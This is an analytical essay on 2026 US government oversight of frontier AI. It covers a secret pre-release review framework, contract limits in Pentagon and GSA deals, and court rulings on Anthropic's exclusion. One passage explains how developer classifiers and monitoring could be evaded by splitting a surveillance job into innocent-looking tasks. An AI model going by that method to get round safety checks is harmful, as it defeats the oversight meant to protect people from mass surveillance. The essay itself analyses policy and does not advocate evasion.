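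American courts have ruled on official requests like this before. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had written to book distributors about titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book, and the state argued that distributors were free to ignore its letters. But the commission also told them that it could recommend prosecution, and the Supreme Court held that the letters amounted to unconstitutional censorship. In 2024 the Court restated the test as whether the recipient could reasonably understand the official to be threatening it. Although the test protects speech, and lawyers disagree about whether releasing a model counts as speech, it is still a sensible way to judge whether a request is really an order. Two weeks after the Anthropic directive, OpenAI could reasonably have sensed a threat.

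### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House went through the framework with companies the next day.

People briefed on those meetings described the contents to reporters. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) says a covered model must be closed-source (its developer keeps the trained parameters private), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. It excludes open-weight models and says it does not restrict them after release, though The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) suggests this could change. Officials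 reportedly asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which would leave earlier internal versions outside the review.

Few people outside those meetings have seen the text. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Democrats in Congress were still pressing for answers in October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

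Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. The framework was still secret in early November, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

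Some of the government's reasons for withholding the framework look weak. It relies partly on a national security exemption that covers only properly classified information. In August, a White House official defended the secrecy by saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Either someone classified the framework later or the government will have trouble defending this exemption in court. The government also claims a privilege for internal deliberations, but Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that final decisions of this kind are "textbook public records".

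Protect Democracy also asked which law authorises the scheme. The government identified one record, a draft of the executive order dated 24 May, and also withheld it. If the scheme is truly voluntary, the lack of a statute hardly matters, because officials can invite a company to show them a model without authorisation from Congress, though they would need a law to make the company wait for their answer.

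### How it compares with a licence

US approval of new medicines is a useful comparison because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also decides whether a company may sell a potentially dangerous product.

| | Approval of a new medicine | Release of a frontier model in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A statute lists the grounds for refusal, and the FDA publishes guidance | The capability test is classified and the framework is secret |
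| Deadline | 180 days, unless the FDA and the company agree on longer | Up to 30 days of government access, with no deadline for a decision |
| Reasons | The FDA tells the company what is wrong with its application | The June directive gave no specific details, according to Anthropic |
| Appeal | The company can seek a hearing and then go to a federal appeals court | The order provides none |
| Equal treatment | All new medicines must meet the same statutory standard | Anthropic got a directive, OpenAI got a request, and open-weight models are reportedly exempt |

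The AI scheme works quickly. Fable was unavailable for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its preview. Many developers would prefer delays of that length to a formal review lasting months. But both delays ended when officials were satisfied, and neither company could have told its customers in advance when that would be.

Some of the secrecy is also justified. If the NSA published its hacking test, developers could train their models to score low on it, and attackers would learn which abilities worry the agency most. Protect Democracy accepts this and asks for the procedure rather than the classified test. Publishing the procedure, including the terms on which companies take part and how officials decide who gets access, would give hackers little help.

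Anthropic would have struggled to challenge the June directive in court. The directive probably rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. The company could still have raised constitutional claims, but it negotiated instead, and its co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick. An appeal should not depend on whether officials get along with the chief executive, but people familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that Amodei's hands-off role had helped reduce friction.

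The unequal treatment is harder to assess. Anthropic said that models already on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do everything the government had objected to, yet the government took no action against them. It may have had a good reason, since a failure of Fable's safeguards might expose the much greater hacking abilities of the underlying Mythos model. But the government has not published its reasons, so a competitor can't tell whether its own model would be treated the same way.

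Smaller companies know even less. A source told Fortune (2026) that only a handful of companies attended the August briefing, and smaller laboratories fear that "government-approved" closed models will gain a lasting advantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes a similar point about open-source developers, whom the White House largely left out. The harm is limited for now, because Axios' sources expect the framework to exclude many companies with less advanced models. But a growing company might learn the rules only when its model became advanced enough to fall under them.

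"De facto licensing" is therefore a slightly generous description of the scheme. In June the government kept models from the public, as a licensing authority can, but without the usual duties to explain its decisions and treat applicants alike. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute makes the process "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Several bills would provide such a statute.

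### One emergency or a standing practice

On a more charitable reading, the scheme is light and cooperative and happened to begin during an emergency. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy sees the June order as cybersecurity policy rather than the start of an AI regulatory regime. On this view, the government learned of a problem with one unusually capable model, used the only legal power it could use quickly, and stopped using it when the company fixed the problem. It then went back to inviting developers to cooperate.

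Several facts support this. Commerce lifted the controls in less than three weeks. Protect Democracy's complaint of 1 September lists no second directive, though the group would have had strong reason to mention one. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have acted similarly over Mythos.

The GPT-5.6 preview fits this reading less well. The government asked OpenAI to hold that model back, although neither the company's announcement nor Altman's post mentioned a flaw in it. The messages clearing trusted partners are stronger evidence against the reading, because they continued until 17 September, eleven weeks after Fable returned. By then the government was routinely deciding who could have early access.

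However, those messages may concern only early access. If a developer can reject the government's list and launch to everyone on the date it chooses, the scheme is much less restrictive than a licence. The best test would be a case in which a leading developer refused a request to delay and released its model anyway, but no such case is known.

Companies have good reasons not to refuse a request. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public a few weeks before the directive, when investors valued it at more than $900 billion. Protect Democracy says two of the leading AI companies were preparing such sales. Investors would not welcome a refusal that could take a company's best product off the market in ninety minutes. The lack of a second directive is therefore weak evidence that the scheme is voluntary, since the government has little need to repeat an order when companies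 comply with requests. The evidence so far suggests that a developer may legally refuse, but that few boards of directors would allow it to.

### Who is bound

In practice the scheme binds developers. They have changed launch dates and added safeguards, and they appear to submit their customer lists for approval. The government told Protect Democracy that it draws the trusted partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director. That gives officials some control over which businesses get a powerful new model first. A bank on the approved list could repair its software weeks before a competitor that was left off, and the competitor might never find out why it was excluded. Conner also raises the open question of whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner.

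The June order subjects the agencies' access to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, insider risk and use. Axios reports that the framework calls for high-security storage, limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses a model. These rules mainly protect the developer's secrets, and the public cannot read them or use the order to enforce them in court.

No published rule requires the agencies to say how many models they have reviewed or why they turned down a proposed partner. The public parts of the scheme also do not prevent an agency from using a model for its own operations while reviewing it.

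The public has also lost a source of information about the government's tests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used to publish evaluations of leading models. Days after the president signed the order, officials reportedly told it to stop, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Hsiao (2026) describes the same instruction in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. Security may justify withholding some results, especially those that show how to misuse a model. But outsiders can no longer check the government's assessment of a model, or whether that assessment was the real reason for delaying the model's release.

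## Whether contract terms and technical safeguards bind a government customer

A developer can limit what a government agency does with a frontier model by writing the limit into a contract or by running software that blocks the forbidden use. The Pentagon agreed to contractual limits in its arrangement with Anthropic, and to a mixture of contract terms and developer-run safeguards (filters, monitoring and access controls) in its arrangement with OpenAI.

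### A customer with unusual powers

In a dispute over a software licence, a seller can often suspend a private company's account and let a court decide later who was right. A company that sells to the US government has usually given up that option. Most standard federal contracts fall under the Contract Disputes Act, and Tillipman explains that suppliers under the act typically have to keep working during a dispute and seek relief afterwards, usually in money. In 2018 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, adopted a rule that applies this to commercial software licences. A supplier that thinks an agency has broken the licence must bring a claim and keep supplying the software while the claim is resolved.

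Money is a poor remedy for misuse of a model. If an agency uses a model to watch Americans, the people it watches suffer the harm, and the developer would struggle to show any loss of its own. The tribunals that hear contract claims against agencies generally can't order an agency to stop. The developer could stop work on the theory that the agency broke the contract first, but it would be in default if a tribunal later disagreed.

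The government also writes many of the rules that its contracts refer to, and its lawyers are the first to decide what those rules mean. Unlike a private customer that promises to obey the law, the government can change those rules or keep its interpretation of them secret.

A government customer can also threaten a supplier in ways that no private customer could. When the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, he posted that the company had to be helpful during the six-month phase-out or face "major civil and criminal consequences". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reproduced the post. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. A supplier may therefore be unable to withdraw its product,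 its last resort in most disputes, when the customer is at war.

### Termination for convenience

An agency can end a standard federal contract whenever it decides that doing so is in the government's interest, even if the supplier has met all its obligations. Lawyers call this termination for convenience, and the supplier has no equivalent right. The agency pays for work already done and for reasonable costs of winding down, but not for the profit the supplier expected on the rest. A supplier can challenge the decision, but it generally has to prove bad faith or an abuse of discretion, and few succeed.

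Governments needed the power to end contracts early so that they could stop buying shells when a war ended. The same power means that an agency never has to break a limit it dislikes in a developer's usage policy, because it can end the contract and buy a similar model from someone who doesn't impose the limit. A developer that knows this will ask for fewer or weaker limits when negotiating the contract.

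The rules on contract terminations may soon change. Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations* reports that the administration has proposed new regulations on terminations, among other subjects, as part of a wider effort to simplify federal purchasing. Tillipman objects to that effort because each standard protection the government removes makes more depend on what the parties happen to negotiate.

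### The same model by three routes

A developer's rights depend heavily on how its model reaches the agency.

| | Standard federal contract for commercial software | Other transaction agreement | Resale through an integrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose usage policy applies | The developer's usual terms, unless the agency negotiates different ones | Whatever the parties agree | The policy the integrator accepted from the developer, so far as the integrator passes it on |
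| Who hears a dispute | The agency's contracting officer, then an appeals board or the Court of Federal Claims | Whoever the agreement names | For a dispute between developer and integrator, an ordinary court or an arbitrator |
| Whether work continues meanwhile | Normally yes | Only if the agreement requires it | The integrator must normally keep serving the agency, and the developer's duty depends on its contract with the integrator |
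| Usual remedy | Money | Whatever the parties agree | Money from the integrator, or an end to its licence |

The first route favours developers more than the Pentagon's rhetoric suggests, since the developer's usual terms are the default. Two common ways of buying make those terms even harder to change. Many agencies get AI, such as Microsoft Copilot, as an upgrade to office software they already license, and Tillipman notes in Washington Technology that renegotiating the AI terms would then mean reopening the whole deal. Others order from a catalogue of contracts that GSA has already negotiated, and they have little authority to alter what GSA accepted. An agency can negotiate from scratch under a different part of the purchasing regulation, but this is slow, so agencies in a hurry avoid it.

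Other transaction agreements, such as the Pentagon's 2025 deals, have no such default because the Contract Disputes Act doesn't apply to them. A developer could negotiate for an outside arbitrator and a right to suspend service, which would give it stronger protection than a standard contract offers. But many of these agreements send disputes to a senior official of the buying agency, and judges have disagreed about which cases involving them the Court of Federal Claims can hear. A developer that negotiated only the permitted uses, and not what happens after a breach, might have nowhere to enforce those limits.

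A developer's position is weakest when it supplies its model through an integrator, which is mainly how Claude reached military users. Palantir and other partners agreed to Anthropic's usage policy and offered Claude inside their own products. If the Pentagon had used Claude for something the policy prohibited, Anthropic's first claim would have been against its own partner. A subcontractor usually can't bring a claim against the government unless the main contractor sponsors it, and a company such as Palantir, whose business depends on the Pentagon, has little reason to sponsor a claim against it.

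Asking how a government used its model can count against a developer. Someone at Anthropic asked Palantir about Claude's part in the Maduro raid. Michael's memorandum of 2 March, which justified the supply chain risk designation, listed as an aggravating factor that Anthropic had "questioned the use of their technology", although the terms agreed with the contractor permitted that use. A developer that holds its rights through an integrator can hardly enforce them without asking such questions, so the government's reaction weakened every other term in the contract.

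### What OpenAI's wording commits the Pentagon to

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as those made by a "social credit" system. The contract language OpenAI published on the same page is narrower than each of them.

The contract permits use of the system "for all lawful purposes". Its limit on weapons says the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where a law, a regulation or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control. If none of those requires human control over a particular weapon, the limit doesn't prohibit the use. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can be satisfied without a person approving each strike. Similarly,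 the limit on automated decisions covers only those for which existing rules require human approval.

The original surveillance clause barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". A Pentagon lawyer could argue that almost any internal procedure makes monitoring constrained, and that data anyone can buy isn't private. Those authorities include an executive order on intelligence, which a president can rewrite.

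If the agreement freezes the rules as they stood at signing, as OpenAI says, that is a real restriction. Tillipman finds limited support for the claim in the published text. Only the weapons directive carries a version date, 25 January 2023, and that date appears in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. The surveillance laws are cited with years, as in "FISA Act of 1978", but those years are part of the laws' names, and Congress has amended that act many times. The unpublished parts of the agreement may settle whether the rules are frozen.

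The amendment of 2 March is considerably better. It provides that, "consistent with applicable laws", the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals. A second sentence records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including by buying or using commercial personal data. Buying such data is often legal, and it was the practice that most worried Amodei. On its face, the amendment gave OpenAI a limit that goes beyond existing law on the point where the Pentagon had refused Anthropic.

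How far the prohibition goes depends on the opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws". They could be a reminder that the laws also apply, or they could mean that the prohibition extends only as far as those laws do, which would still permit lawful purchases of data. The second reading makes the sentence about commercial data nearly pointless, and courts usually avoid such readings. Tillipman nevertheless leans towards it, because the rest of the published agreement defines its limits by reference to legal authorities that the Pentagon interprets. OpenAI would have a respectable argument in court for the first reading, but the Pentagon would be acting on its own reading long before a court heard that argument.

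The word "intentionally" creates a different problem. Suppose an officer asks the model to use purchased phone data to map everyone in contact with a foreign arms dealer, and the answer includes the names and home addresses of two hundred Americans. The officer didn't set out to watch them, so the department could say it complied, even though it now holds much the same information as it would after a deliberate search. The published text doesn't define "domestic surveillance" or require special handling of such results. Tillipman warns that without a definition or handling rules, the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition".

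OpenAI also reports that the Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the service, and that serving them would take a new agreement. This may be the most useful protection, because it depends on who the user is, which is much easier to check than what the user intends. It would exclude the Defense Intelligence Agency, which has admitted buying Americans' location data. But OpenAI describes this assurance in its own words rather than quoting contract language for it. The assurance also doesn't clearly cover intelligence staff in military commands, and the agreement keeps a paragraph of rules for "intelligence activities", which suggests that the parties expected some. OpenAI could also sign a new agreement at any time, perhaps without telling the public.

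OpenAI says that, "as with any contract", it could terminate if the Pentagon breaks the terms. But suppliers under standard federal contracts generally have no such right, though OpenAI may have negotiated one. Tillipman notes that putting existing law into a contract does help the company in one respect. OpenAI could not sue to protect other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could treat a violation of those rights as a breach of its own agreement.

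### The clause for civilian agencies

In March 2026, a week after the break with Anthropic, GSA proposed terms that would have extended the Pentagon's approach to civilian agencies. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It also provided that the system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or conduct analyses because of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

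The ban on refusals went further than the licence. Under the licence alone, an agency could have made any lawful request, but the supplier's filters might still have blocked it. *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026), an alert from the law firm Jenner & Block, concluded that suppliers could not have used standard content moderation, built-in guardrails or default refusals to decline a government request. However, the draft did not require anyone to retrain a model. A supplier would apparently have had to switch off a separate filter, but could have kept refusals that came from the model's training. This distinction makes some practical sense because a filter is far easier to remove, but it would have given developers a reason to move their limits from the filter into the model.

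GSA dropped both provisions in June after heavy criticism from industry. Under the revised draft, the government could use a model only for the work described in the contract or order, and only through commercially available features, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

GSA issued the current version at the end of September as a class deviation, a departure from its own purchasing regulation for a whole class of contracts. It became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the changes from the June draft and mentions no return of the broad licence or the ban on refusals. The clause overrides any supplier's terms of service that conflict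 with it, as the law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. But the clause mostly protects government data, so a usage policy that prohibits surveillance would probably not conflict with it and would still apply.

The government kept some leverage over how models behave. It may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and may suspend use "at any time". The June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had fixed a performance problem. If an agency terminates for cause, the supplier may have to pay the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the order. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who worries that officials could label content they dislike "ideological" and refuse to work with its supplier. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final text leaves less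 room for political misuse than earlier drafts did.

Suppliers must also warn the government within seven days of a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails. Civilian agencies therefore now have a contractual interest in keeping some of the safeguards that the March draft would have told suppliers to disable. A civilian buyer such as a housing agency can still buy Claude or a rival model largely on the developer's usual terms, while the Pentagon insists on "any lawful use".

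### Two technical arrangements

Anthropic supplied the Pentagon with Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security customers. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score. According to the district court, Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block anything or change how the model behaves. Some of Anthropic's training carries over, so Claude Gov may still refuse certain requests. But the court found that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means.

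In practice, Anthropic was relying on the Pentagon to obey the policy and on its own partners to report any violations. The company lost a $200 million agreement because it defended two limits, though it would probably never have noticed if the Pentagon had breached them. The limits still had some value, but only because military lawyers tend to take a written prohibition seriously and an officer who ignored one would have had to explain why.

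OpenAI describes nearly the opposite arrangement, in which its models run only in the cloud, behind what it calls its safety stack. The stack includes classifiers, which are smaller programs that label requests or answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and OpenAI can update them as it sees fit. Engineers with security clearances work with the users, and OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that the Pentagon isn't crossing its red lines. Tillipman suggests in an abstract on George Washington University's law school website that these controls might restrict the government more than the explicit limits Anthropic wanted.

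Technical safeguards might bind a government customer, but a classifier assesses a request mostly by its content, and the same request can be harmless or illegal depending on facts outside it. "Match these phone locations to home addresses" looks the same whether or not a judge has issued a warrant, and whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to people in Ohio. A careful user could also split the job into small, innocent-looking tasks and combine the results in other software. If OpenAI made its classifiers strict enough to catch this, they would also block a good deal of legitimate intelligence work, and the Pentagon would object with some justification.

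The engineers could ask what a request was for, which no classifier can do very well. But they need clearances that the government grants and can withdraw, and secrecy laws restrict whom they may tell about what they see. If one of them saw a clear breach, OpenAI's cleared managers might learn of it, but the public would not unless someone was willing to risk prosecution.

OpenAI's argument that its contract rules out fully autonomous weapons is also weaker than the company suggests. OpenAI says such weapons would need a model on an "edge" device, such as a computer aboard a drone, which the contract doesn't allow. That is plausible for a drone that has to keep fighting after an enemy jams its radio, but a weapon with a working data link could take its instructions from a model in a distant data centre. Tillipman cites a report that Claude, running inside Palantir's Maven system, generated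 proposed targets during the war with Iran. If officers approved such lists without checking them, a model in the cloud would in effect be choosing the targets.

### When a filter blocks a lawful use

The published contract doesn't settle what happens if one of OpenAI's classifiers blocks something the Pentagon considers lawful, which will probably happen eventually. The Pentagon could cite the phrases "all lawful purposes" and "operational requirements". OpenAI could cite the same sentence's condition that use be subject to "well-established safety and oversight protocols", along with its own claim to have "full discretion" over the safety stack. The Pentagon might reply that "well-established" refers to its own protocols, not to a classifier OpenAI recently changed. Unpublished terms may give one side the better argument.

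The main advantage of a technical safeguard over a promise is that it stays in place during a dispute. OpenAI controls the software, so the Pentagon would have to persuade the company to lift the block. Under Claude Gov, Anthropic would have had to persuade the Pentagon to stop the disputed use.

But OpenAI would quickly come under pressure. In his January memo, Hegseth told officials to use models without usage policy constraints. Tillipman thinks this can reasonably be read to cover technical guardrails as well as contract terms. Memorandum 11, issued three months after OpenAI's amendment, requires agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable or degrade a system on which the armed forces depend. A classifier that blocks a commander's request during an operation looks very much like what that provision forbids. The Pentagon has not said publicly how OpenAI's arrangement complies.

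Altman seems to think the government tolerates OpenAI's safety stack. Tillipman quotes him telling staff that he hoped the company's models would be good enough for the government to work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. If he is right, whether the contract terms and safeguards legally bind the government matters less than how much worse the competitor's model is. A safeguard that causes a few annoying refusals a month might survive for years, but if one blocked a programme the Pentagon cared about, the Pentagon would probably renegotiate the contract or terminate it for convenience.

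### The surveillance programme of 2001

The American warrantless surveillance programme, which began in October 2001, is a hard test for all these designs because officials did not think they were breaking the law. President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept communications between the United States and other countries without court orders when it suspected a link to terrorism. The NSA also collected records of Americans' phone calls and internet messages in bulk. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act appeared to require court approval for much of this, but John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, secretly advised that the act could not restrict the president's wartime powers in this way. The New York Times revealed part of the programme in December 2005.

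If the NSA had used a frontier model to search what it collected, a contract for "any lawful use" would not have alerted the supplier to any legal problem. Like the phone companies, the supplier would have received an assurance that the work was legal, but could not have read the legal opinion behind it. In March 2004 the Justice Department's new leaders concluded that part of the programme had no sound legal basis and refused to certify it. The president renewed the programme anyway, with the White House counsel's signature in place of the attorney general's, but changed it within weeks, after senior officials threatened to resign. A supplier relying on the word "lawful" would not have known that the government's own lawyers disagreed about whether the programme was legal.

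OpenAI's version of that standard would have done better, mainly because it excludes the NSA, which would not have had the model if the exclusion had held. But the NSA could have asked for a new agreement, and in the weeks after the attacks of 11 September most American companies would have been eager to sign one. Once it had one, the published wording would have helped much less. Holding the agency to surveillance law as it stood in 2001 would have made no difference, because Yoo argued that the president could override that law. The administration also insisted that the calls it intercepted were international, so it would have denied that intercepting them was "domestic surveillance". That would have been harder to claim about the bulk records of calls within the United States.

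Anthropic's named prohibition on mass surveillance of Americans would have applied whether or not the programme was legal. Collecting the call records of millions of people seems a clear breach. Intercepting the calls of selected suspects probably isn't "mass" surveillance, so that half of the programme might have been within the terms. But Anthropic would not have known about either half at the time. With a model it could not monitor or switch off, it would have learned of the breach from a newspaper more than four years later, and could then have done little except decline to supply the next version.

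Live monitoring would have had the best chance of catching the programme early. A classifier might have flagged the enormous number of American phone numbers within days, and an engineer might have asked about them. But the government might not have let the engineer see them. It restricted knowledge of the programme so tightly that it did not tell the NSA's own inspector general until 2002, and it could have made excluding OpenAI's staff and classifiers a condition of the work.

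Seeing the breach would not have been enough either. The phone companies were in much the position that OpenAI describes, since the communications passed through their own buildings and they could have refused to help, but most cooperated. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, found a secret room in San Francisco where equipment copied internet traffic for the NSA, and went public in 2006, after he retired. OpenAI's engineers have security clearances, which Klein did not, so they would take a much greater legal risk by speaking out. Customers sued the companies, and in 2008 Congress gave immunity to those that had acted on the government's written assurances.

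One phone company, Qwest, reportedly refused to hand over its call records without a court order. It knew what the government wanted, had the technical means to withhold it, and didn't accept an official's word that the request was legal. An AI developer would need all three to enforce a limit against a government customer, and would also have to be able to survive the government's response.

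## Whether courts protect a supplier that refuses

Anthropic has survived the government's response so far, partly because a court in California blocked most of it within a month. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, has upheld the rest. As the rulings stand, the Pentagon may exclude a supplier from military work for refusing a contract term, but it may not order other companies to stop dealing with that supplier.

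### The orders and the two statutes

On 27 February, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline expired, the president posted that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then wrote on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would bar military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as answering customers' emails.

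Michael finished his four-page risk memo afterwards, on Monday 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. Later that week the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The order also covered contractors' work for the Pentagon.

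Hegseth relied on two statutes. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared that a globalised technology industry left military systems open to attack. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The head of the Pentagon | The head of any executive agency |
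| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a technology product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none | Before the decision, unless national security makes the matter urgent |
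| Which court hears a challenge | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Under either statute, the official must first find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

Anthropic had to split its case because Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit hear cases under section 4713. It contested the section 3252 designation and the two February orders in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, where Judge Rita Lin suspended all three on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion under section 4713. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse) against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. This order left the merits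 undecided, as the law firm Jones Walker stresses, but allowed the Pentagon to keep excluding Claude in the meantime.

### What counts as a supply chain risk

In her final ruling of 27 August, Lin read section 3252 as targeting "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". She wrote that a supplier does not become an adversary of the United States by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms. If it did, the Pentagon could use the statute against any company it found difficult.

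Judge Gregory Katsas, writing in September for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that section 4713 does not require a bad motive. The trade association CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) sets out his reasoning. He took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On his reading, the section concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". His conclusion is close to Thayer's argument for AFPI that a supplier can create an operational risk without intending sabotage.

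The two rulings can both be right on this point. "Adversary" and "subvert" imply hostility, but neither word appears in the definition Katsas had to apply. Congress also attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from Katsas's reading because she thought Congress had written section 4713 for "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor counts as a risk if it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. The passages CCIA quotes show her arguing that Anthropic did not meet the definition, although the Clearinghouse's summary says she argued that it did.

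To illustrate Henderson's warning, suppose the Pentagon licenses a word processor for 500 people and the software locks out the 501st. The supplier has used its control over the product to decline a use, which seems to satisfy both of Katsas's definitions. Nobody would treat this as a threat to national security, and an official would still have to find that excluding the supplier was necessary. If the definitions are that broad, though, nearly all the protection for suppliers comes from that finding, which courts are reluctant to second-guess.

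### Refusing a term and talking about it

Katsas rejected Anthropic's free speech claim because he thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for supporting stricter AI regulation. In its April order, the D.C. Circuit had similarly called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the determination, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

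Lin thought the government had punished Anthropic for arguing in public. In his post, Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had worked under the two disputed limits for about two years, and the record doesn't mention a supply chain risk before the disagreement became public.

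The government answered that it would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin was not persuaded, but one of her reasons is weak. The government's lawyers had told her that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said, and she concluded from this that the company would have been punished even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms. But Hegseth had offered on 24 February not to punish the company if it accepted them, and there is little reason to think he would have designated a company that had just agreed to what he wanted.

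The scope of the February orders is better evidence for her view. The president barred the supplier from agencies with no military role, and Hegseth told contractors to cut unrelated commercial ties with it. Wanting different contract terms might explain why the Pentagon dropped the supplier, but it does not explain these broader measures.

This difference in scope also affected the legal test. Courts apply a test that is more lenient to the government when it reacts to a contractor's speech as a customer, for example by ending a contract. Lin held that the government had gone far beyond a customer's decisions, so that test did not apply, though she said Anthropic would have won under it too. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only an exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which looks much more like a customer's decision.

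Neither court held that the Constitution protects the refusal itself. Lin protected Anthropic's right to explain its refusal, so a supplier that rejected a term without comment would get little help from her reasoning. Retaliation would also be much harder to prove if a future Pentagon head avoided Hegseth's mistakes and had officials write a memo about operational needs and post nothing on social media.

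Lin asked the government's lawyer about the clearest case, whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. He was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

### Notice before the decision or after it

Section 4713 normally entitles a supplier to notice and a chance to respond before the agency decides. If an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the agency may act first and hear the supplier as soon as practicable afterwards. Katsas found that the Pentagon had met its constitutional duty because it promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then gave the company a fair chance to contest them.

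That opportunity worked less smoothly for Anthropic. The company told the court that it received the full determination of 3 March only on 19 March, ten days after it had sued. On 4 June it told the court that it had received the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration. By then the judges had already heard oral argument, and the exclusion had been in force for three months.

Lin saw no emergency that would justify skipping advance notice under section 3252. The Pentagon decided when any new version of Claude went into service, so it had time to wait for Anthropic's reply before acting on a worry about future versions. In that reply, Anthropic could also have corrected Michael's mistaken belief that the company could disable Claude during an operation.

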